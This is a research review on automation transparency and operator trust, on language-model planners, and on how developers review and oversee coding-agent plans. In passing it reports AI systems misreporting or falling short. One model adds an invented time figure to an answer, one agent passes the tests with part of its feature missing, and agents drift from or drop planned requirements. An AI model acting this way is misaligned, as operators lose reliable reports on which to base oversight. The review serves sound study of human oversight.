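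The two experiments also differed in how people responded when they saw only the recommendation. When the map showed hazards on both routes, correct rejections rose from 46 to 83 per cent, while correct acceptances fell from 93 to 69 per cent. The average score fell from 14.1 to 13.2, not far above the 12 that a participant would get by accepting everything. People with more information about the world were readier to reject advice, including good advice, but the comparison is between separate groups of volunteers, and weighing two sets of hazards is a harder task.

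### When more information stopped helping

Bhaskara compared five studies, including Mercado and colleagues' study and an earlier publication of Wright's convoy work. Showing operators the machine's reasoning often improved performance, but adding further information did not reliably improve it.

In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants directed a team of soldiers and a robot along a route, trying to use as little fuel and battery charge as possible. Those who saw the software's reasoning used less fuel than those who saw only basic information. When the display also predicted how each choice would affect total resource use, participants used more fuel than with reasoning alone.

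Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) asked people questions about a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Adding predicted outcomes to a display of the robot's reasoning improved people's understanding. When the display also included uncertainty information, scores did not differ significantly from those with any other display. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm operators. But the result doesn't establish that uncertainty information did harm, because scores were not significantly lower with it than with predicted outcomes and reasoning alone.

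The studies are also hard to compare because their fuller displays added different kinds of information. Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty, the convoy work added the age of a report, and other studies added predicted outcomes. Bhaskara concludes that the research had not settled how much information, or what type, operators need.

### More agreement, but few extra rejections

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes earlier work in which both correct acceptances and correct rejections improved. Later experiments have mostly found improvement only in correct acceptances.

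*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. On each mission they chose between two unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended the wrong one a quarter of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Students could see when the software had left out a condition because the symbol for it was missing from the graph.

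The fuller display increased correct acceptances but not correct rejections. Participants decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more, but they also became more inclined to agree with it. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency reduced correct rejections.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, correct acceptances rose from 88 to 94 per cent with a fuller display, again with no overall effect on correct rejections. This is useful because people turned down half as many good recommendations. If a planner is usually right and the operator's own plans are much worse, this may even be more valuable than an increase in correct rejections, but operators would still approve as many bad plans as before.

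In two experiments reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), neither a permanent fuller display nor one that participants could request made their decisions more accurate. Participants who could request it did so on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Higher transparency did improve accuracy when the researchers pooled their studies of this task, so the average benefit may be real but too small to appear in every experiment.

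Perhaps the recommendation itself discourages people from checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by showing 142 students the same supporting information with and without a recommendation. Recommendations made the students' choices faster and more accurate, but made the students worse at noticing when the supporting information was wrong. The extra information significantly improved choices only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendation is not a simple remedy.

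The same pattern appears outside vehicles. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. With one overall recommendation, people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8 per cent of cases. When the AI also gave explanations and separate advice for each type of data, the figure rose to 66.9 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have reached by always following the AI. The improvement came from following the AI more often, not from distinguishing good advice from bad.

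### Why the results differ

None of the three studies in Bhaskara's review that measured workload found a significant overall difference between fuller and sparser displays. This is evidence against the explanation, which researchers often suggest, that too much information overloads the operator. In Wright's experiment 1, adding the age of the report lowered the average rating for time pressure from 62 to 46 out of 100, and for frustration from 49 to 34. The addition was only a single phrase, which is unlikely to cause overload. The explanation may still apply to long displays, and people who cope by skipping some of the information might not report a high workload.

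Time pressure has a clearer effect. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit made decisions less accurate. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from having less time. Hurried operators may therefore do worse with any display, but this doesn't explain why the age of a report would reduce correct rejections.

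Vague statements of uncertainty better explain some of the failures. In the 2024 experiment, half the participants also learned whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right. At lower confidence they rejected more wrong recommendations, but also more right ones, so they gained nothing overall. Advice with a 60 per cent chance of being right is still worth accepting if the operator knows nothing else. The "somewhat confident" label is useful only if it leads the operator to check something, and it doesn't identify what to check.

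The same paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence level were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some rejected all low-confidence advice, which worked because only 25 per cent of it was right.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task about avoiding collisions at sea. But people followed the software's advice more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it used. The uncertainty statements of Mercado and colleagues were specific too. Unlike "somewhat confident", a warning about fog and speed identifies something to consider. Because the tasks differed, this comparison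 only suggests that naming a plan's doubtful dependencies is better than giving the plan one confidence score.

Explanations can also persuade people whether or not the advice is sound. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when explanations cited sources or when wrong explanations were inconsistent.

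Making people generally more sceptical does not solve this. The same review describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a disclaimer, answers that the AI only implied, and highlighting of uncertain words. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not help people rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

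The information people use may affect how much they rely on an AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so the reason may be that people who already distrusted the AI made more use of the evidence.

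Persuasion fits the newer results well, but it can't explain why showing the reasoning increased correct rejections in Mercado and colleagues' study and in Wright's experiment 1. This may be because participants in both had separate information to compare with the reasoning. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog and the commander reported that the fog had cleared, participants could see from the stated reason that the recommendation was wrong. In the Australian vehicle task, participants had to find an error in the software's calculation, which takes more effort than comparing two statements. Reasoning may therefore help people reject bad advice mainly when it includes a fact they can check.

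### What a fair test would measure

None of these experiments isolated the effect of showing information about sensitivity, reliance on single agents or assumptions. The closest is the age of the report in Wright's convoy task, but that is a single detail about a source. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Stowers and colleagues (2016) in which participants saw a stated assumption, "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly". However, it appeared only together with uncertainty information, so its separate effect is unknown. Pharmer and colleagues told people what the software generally considered, not what a particular plan depended on.

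A fair test would give every group the same plans and recommendations. One group would see only the steps. Other groups would each also see one kind of dependency, such as which vehicle is essential to the goal. A comparison group would also see unrelated text of the same length, to check whether extra text alone changes people's decisions.

The plans should come in pairs. In both plans, a vehicle due for repair is assigned to photograph the objective, but only the second plan has another vehicle that can take over. Operators who understand the dependency will reject the first plan and accept the second, while those who have merely become more cautious will reject both.

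Besides the two rates, researchers should measure decision time, the harm from failed missions and what operators do after rejecting a plan. Chen and colleagues count a wrong correction as an error even when the operator was right to override the software. Researchers should also ask operators to predict which losses would stop the plan, though a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, reports that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. The test should include some displays that omit a real dependency, because operators may take a short list as proof that nothing else matters.

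Such a test needs many bad plans. Mercado and colleagues found that correct rejections rose from 67 to 81 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise that large, each group would have to judge about 150 bad plans. The real number would be higher, because this calculation treats several decisions by the same person as independent, which they are not. If only 3 per cent of plans were bad, as with the best tool in DASH-3, each group would have to review about 5,000 plans to encounter 150 bad ones.

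Experimenters avoid this problem by using software that is wrong much more often. In the vehicle experiments with known error rates, it was wrong in 20 to 38 per cent of cases. People who see a mistake every few minutes have good reason to keep checking, but an operator who has approved hundreds of sound plans in a row may stop reading the dependencies. A display that works in the laboratory would therefore also need a trial in which failures are rare.

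## What changes when a language model writes the plan?

Language models now write many plans as text. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. A programmer who asks one for a new feature can first get a numbered list of the files it will change, in what order and why. The same program writes the plan and carries it out. The list looks much like the output of a classical planner, but it is not derived from a domain model.

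A classical planner adds a step only after checking its preconditions, and software can record the result of each check. A language model generates a plan from its instructions, the files it has read and what it learned in training, and this process doesn't require it to check preconditions. If the plan changes the database before the search index, the order may reflect a real dependency or just a common pattern in programming. If the programmer asks for the reason, the model generates an explanation that may be correct but isn't a record of how it produced the plan.

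Planning ability is no longer the main difference between language models and classical planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested both on 360 newly generated problems written in PDDL, the standard language for domain models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner 234, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. Language models don't guarantee that a plan is valid, so the researchers ran each plan through a validator, which checks every step against the domain model.

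Software can recover the causal links from a domain model and an ordered list of actions, whether a search algorithm or a language model wrote the list. But the operator of a free-text plan has no domain model, and nobody has written one for adding a feature to a web application.

### Pairing a language model with a formal planner

One remedy is to have the language model write the formal description and leave the planning to a classical planner. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) notes that this separates two difficult problems, interpreting what the user wants and finding a plan that achieves it. Operators can also use software to compute the dependencies in the resulting plan.

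In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in informal language. Every model translated more than 92 per cent correctly, and the best reached 96 per cent. Ambiguous wording caused some of the errors. If errors were independent, a mission with 20 goals would contain at least one wrong goal more than half the time, even at 96 per cent accuracy.

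Besides the translated goals, the planner needs a domain model, which lists the actions with their preconditions and effects. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a system that generates the whole model from a description in ordinary language. However, according to *TESS* (2026), most methods that combine language models with classical planners still handle only small problems and perform poorly when there are many objects.

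Some translation errors, such as an undeclared object or a missing starting fact, are easy to catch because they can make the problem invalid or unsolvable. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the planner's failure as a signal for correcting the translation. An error that leaves the problem solvable gives no such signal. If the language model omits the requirement that a camera have a clear view, the planner receives an easier problem and returns a plan that passes every check. The operator therefore has to review the translation as well as the plan.

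Alternatively, a formal planner can make the plan and a language model can explain it. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, built such an assistant for a simulated rover that has 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach its exit point. Scientists can ask about the route in their own vocabulary. They can also have the assistant rerun the planner with a later start or a different order of sites, or simulate the plan many times at varying speeds. In one check of 200 simulated runs, 99.5 per cent finished in time. Operators can use such answers to judge how sensitive the plan is to change, and the answers come from the planner and simulator rather than from the language model's general knowledge.

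Ho and colleagues tested the assistant on 115 questions and measured how far the planner's data and the mission documents supported its factual claims. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 per cent with both the planning tools and the documents, and 72.6 per cent with the tools alone. Unsurprisingly, it scored only 26.7 per cent with just the question, when it had no information about the plan. The answers that failed with full access were about planner features that the documents didn't explain.

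A false detail can be hard to spot among true ones. When asked how much time the plan had to spare, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 added a breakdown by leg of the route and attributed 1.4 hours to the leg for the third drill site, a figure no tool had supplied. A scientist deciding where the rover had time for a delay might rely on that figure.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a language model to plan two drives for the Perseverance rover. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so the engineers cannot steer the rover as it moves. They have to approve a complete route and find out later how the drive went.

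*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA JPL, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude planned a route using orbital images and terrain slope data. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables before sending them. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

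The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. They divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures from the rover's cameras, which the model had not received, showed the ripples there more clearly. Sand is a serious hazard for Mars rovers, and Spirit got stuck in it in 2009 and never got out.

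The engineers could make this correction only because they knew what information the planner had not used. A simulation can test whether the rover will manage a route over the modelled terrain, but the engineers had pictures that showed the real terrain better. If the plan listed the sources the planner had not used, a less experienced operator would know to look at those pictures.

Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often such routes would fail. The company that makes the model also supplied the account of the corrections. NASA has published an orbital image showing the AI-planned and actual routes for the rover's second drive, so outsiders can at least compare the two.

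### Trust in plausible plans

Most people who receive a plan from a language model have far less to compare it with than the JPL engineers, who had years of experience with rover routes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. Three of the assistant's six plans were flawed. One put two currency transactions into a single step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step.

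Half of the participants could not edit the plans. Depending on the task and the group, between 79 and 97 per cent of them trusted the flawed plans, and between 81 and 97 per cent trusted the correct ones. Both averages were 87 per cent, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was sound.

Trusting a flawed plan could still lead to the right result. When the assistant worked alone, one plan that the researchers had graded as flawed succeeded 78 per cent of the time. One they had graded as correct succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, because the assistant tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. Someone who judged that plan perfectly would still not have predicted the failure.

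The other participants could edit the plans, but this didn't make their trust more accurate. Their edits raised the worst plan's score from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but lowered the correct plans' scores from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Current models write far better plans, so flaws should be rarer now, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to notice.

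Asking the model to improve its plan may not help either. In an exploratory study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a round of refinement seemed to raise people's trust without making them better at evaluating the plan.

### Waypoint: labelling what a plan takes for granted

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and drafts a plan before it changes any code. The developer can approve the plan or ask for revisions. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about how they review such plans.

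Five interviewees had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to inspect the result. This can be a sensible use of time, as when one interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. It can also waste time, as another found after skipping a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. A third said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because they were asked for confirmation so often.

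Closer reading would not have solved every problem. One agent proposed a connection that was impossible because of a network restriction documented only deep in another team's wiki. An interviewee said other constraints existed only "in someone's head".

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for a code editor, to make such gaps visible. It instructs the agent to list the plan's important assumptions and to label each one by its support:

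| Support for the assumption | What the plan must also give |
|---|---|
| Evidence in the repository, the project's stored files | The file and the relevant piece of code |
| A claim from a named outside source | The source, and either a planned check or the consequence if the claim is false |
| A check planned for later | A link to that check |
| Nothing | The consequence if the assumption is false |

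The plan also lists which code, documents and outside systems the agent inspected and which it could not reach. In the network example, a note that the agent could not access the other team's wiki would have shown the developer where to look. For each important decision, the plan includes the alternatives that the agent rejected. A classical plan's provenance record leaves these out. Each phase ends with completion criteria, and the plan marks the ones that only a person can judge. Material that only the agent needs goes in collapsed sections.

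The developer can reject an assumption, attach a comment to any passage, edit the text or add a criterion. The agent then revises the plan, and Waypoint keeps the old version with its comments.

The agent that produces these labels is still a language model. It chooses which assumptions to list and rates how well each is supported. A link to a file lets the developer check a label quickly, but the developer has no label to check if the agent leaves an assumption out. To reduce such omissions, Waypoint has the agent reread its draft for unstated assumptions. Felder and colleagues do not report how many assumptions the plans still missed or how many labels were wrong.

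### Better judgement or more confidence?

In an experiment by Felder and colleagues, sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. They planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of either Claude Code or Codex. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks. The developers worked on each plan until they were ready to accept it, and agents later carried out all 32 plans without supervision.

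| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' requests, questions and approvals | 54 | 83 |
| – asking for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| – correcting what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Felt able to judge the plan's assumptions (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
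| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers were more willing to authorise the plan when they used Waypoint. However, they did not score significantly better on a comprehension quiz, or rate their understanding significantly higher when asked about each plan separately. But when asked to compare the two tools directly, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

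This pattern could mean that Waypoint made people more confident without making them better judges. Their confidence may also have been justified, because they had spent longer on the plan and corrected more of it. The quiz is weak evidence either way, because it had only three questions and two of them were about the existing code rather than the plan. It could easily have missed a real improvement.

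The experiment could not show whether developers became better at rejecting bad plans, because it had no known bad plans for them to reject. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, and so did 16 runs in which the agent had no plan. Judged by these tests, greater willingness to accept a plan was always correct, whether or not the developer had good reasons for it. The tests were incomplete, though, since one agent in the ordinary mode passed them after finishing only the server side of its feature, without the planned web and mobile parts.

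The two ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Felder and colleagues tested more than 20 ratings separately, and with that many tests, chance alone sometimes produces differences like those for judging assumptions (p = 0.031) and willingness to authorise (p = 0.035). The evidence that developers felt more in control is stronger (p = 0.004), but people can feel in control without judging well.

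The developers asked for better evidence. They made more requests about tests and required behaviour and fewer about the plan's presentation, so they focused more on things that could make the software fail. However, Waypoint's checklists invite such requests, and the study did not assess whether each one improved the plan. Testing whether the labels help would require plans with false assumptions, some labelled as unsupported and others missing from the list. If developers caught the labelled assumptions but accepted more of the unlisted ones, they would be relying on the labels too much.

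### When the agent departs from the plan

Unlike Perseverance, which received its route as commands, a coding agent receives its plan as text among its other instructions. It chooses each action based on everything then in its context, so the plan may have less influence as error messages and file contents accumulate.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent that fixes software bugs (Felder and colleagues cite an earlier count of 16,991). Each run used one of four language models. The agent's standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. This plan comes with the agent, and the researchers wrote the variations on it, so the study measures how well agents follow a plan they are given, not how well they write one.

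They scored each run for compliance:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that the agent performed, and POC is the share that it performed in the right order. PPF starts at 1 and falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for PPC, 0.5 for POC and 1 for PPF. Its compliance score is 0.63, which seems moderate even though the agent never tested its patch.

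All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. Leaving out a single phase could do more harm than giving no plan, especially if the model relied on that phase or had no default behavior to replace it. One model also began to issue malformed commands in hundreds of these runs, so part of the harm came from errors in using its tools. The result is a good reason to check a plan for missing phases, but it doesn't show how much damage a false assumption would do.

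Agents often depart from a plan, and doing so is sometimes useful. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found that agents drifted in 86 per cent of ordinary runs on one set of software problems and 78 per cent on another. In some successful runs, agents did work outside the plan that appeared productive. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one model often skipped the reproduction phase when the bug was easy, and some agents working without a plan fixed bugs they had failed to fix with one. Even so, repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models.

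An operator therefore needs to see where the agent departed from the plan and why, but developers may not check. Felder and colleagues cite interviews in which developers reviewed less of the code because they assumed that agents would follow their plans. In Felder and colleagues' own interviews, one participant barely read the finished code because they had "already" seen it in the plan. Another had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out.

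In the Waypoint experiment, the researchers traced 51 requests that developers had added to their plans. Agents carried out 94 per cent of the requests made with Waypoint and 61 per cent of those made with the ordinary plan mode. If the requests were independent, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.006). But the requests came from only 13 people, and developers made different kinds of request with each tool.

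The gap also reflects the agents' instructions more than the developers' judgement. Six of the seven requests that agents missed in the ordinary mode were for tests, a final check or delivery in stages. Waypoint instructs its agent to go through the criteria for each phase and attach evidence, which makes such omissions less likely. Its agent missed two requests, both about the feature itself. In one case, it wrote the server code for restoring deleted items but left out the requested interface.

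The extra checking raised the average cost of an implementation from $3.29 to $4.15 and the average duration from 15.0 to 21.7 minutes. The agents marked as complete all 161 criteria they could check, and left another 49 for people to judge. The developers never inspected the evidence, so the study doesn't show whether such records would help them find a departure. Felder and colleagues recommend that records keep the agent's account of its own work separate from any independent check.

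### Provenance for language-model agents

A provenance record includes evidence of what an agent did, along with the prompts, models and data involved. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's standard vocabulary for provenance to cover these. The accompanying software records each prompt, the model that received it, the response, the tools the agent used, and the input and output data. An engineer can then ask which data led to a decision, what the decision affected later, and where an error came from.

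They demonstrated it on a system for 3D-printing metal parts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of a part, a physics simulation scores several control options and a language model chooses one, partly based on its earlier choices. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. Because each choice can influence the next, one bad choice can affect every later layer. With the record, an engineer can trace the error to the layer, prompt and data where it began.

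Such a record shows what the model received, but not what the plan needs. A classical planner checks every precondition, so what it receives is closely connected to what its plan depends on. But a language model may receive 50 facts and write a plan that needs only three of them, and support sets built from the record would treat all 50 as necessary. The plan may also need something that was in none of the prompts, such as a rule of thumb from the model's training, which the record would omit. The record is therefore better for tracing a known error than for finding out which losses would make the plan fail.

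Several research groups are trying to record narrower dependencies, so that an agent can tell which of its stored conclusions to withdraw when a fact changes. Their systems revive the idea of truth maintenance, but have to find the links between beliefs in ordinary language:

- *PACMI* (2026) traces which memories depend on outdated evidence. In its tests, annotators supplied the links, and extracting them from text remains future work.
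- *TRACE* (2026) has a language model propose possible links and then verify them. If a traveller changes destination, a recommendation for the old one no longer applies, whereas a conversation about trains leaves the itinerary intact. The method does not guarantee that it will find every unstated dependency.
- *DeepRewind* (2026) keeps a graph of the claims, assumptions and plans that depend on a research agent's earlier commitments, so that the agent can undo only the affected work when one of them fails.

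*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgements about dependencies can cause both missed and unnecessary revisions. An unnecessary revision wastes time, while a missed one leaves the agent working from a conclusion that is no longer supported, and an operator who checks the same dependency links will not see the error.

Recording reasons at the time of a decision avoids some of this guesswork. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), agents record what each verdict is based on when they reach it. In the main test, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37 per cent fewer checks, but it helped only where the agent had recorded its reasons. SHOP3 can record a dependency automatically when it checks a precondition, whereas a language-model agent has to identify the dependency before it can record it.
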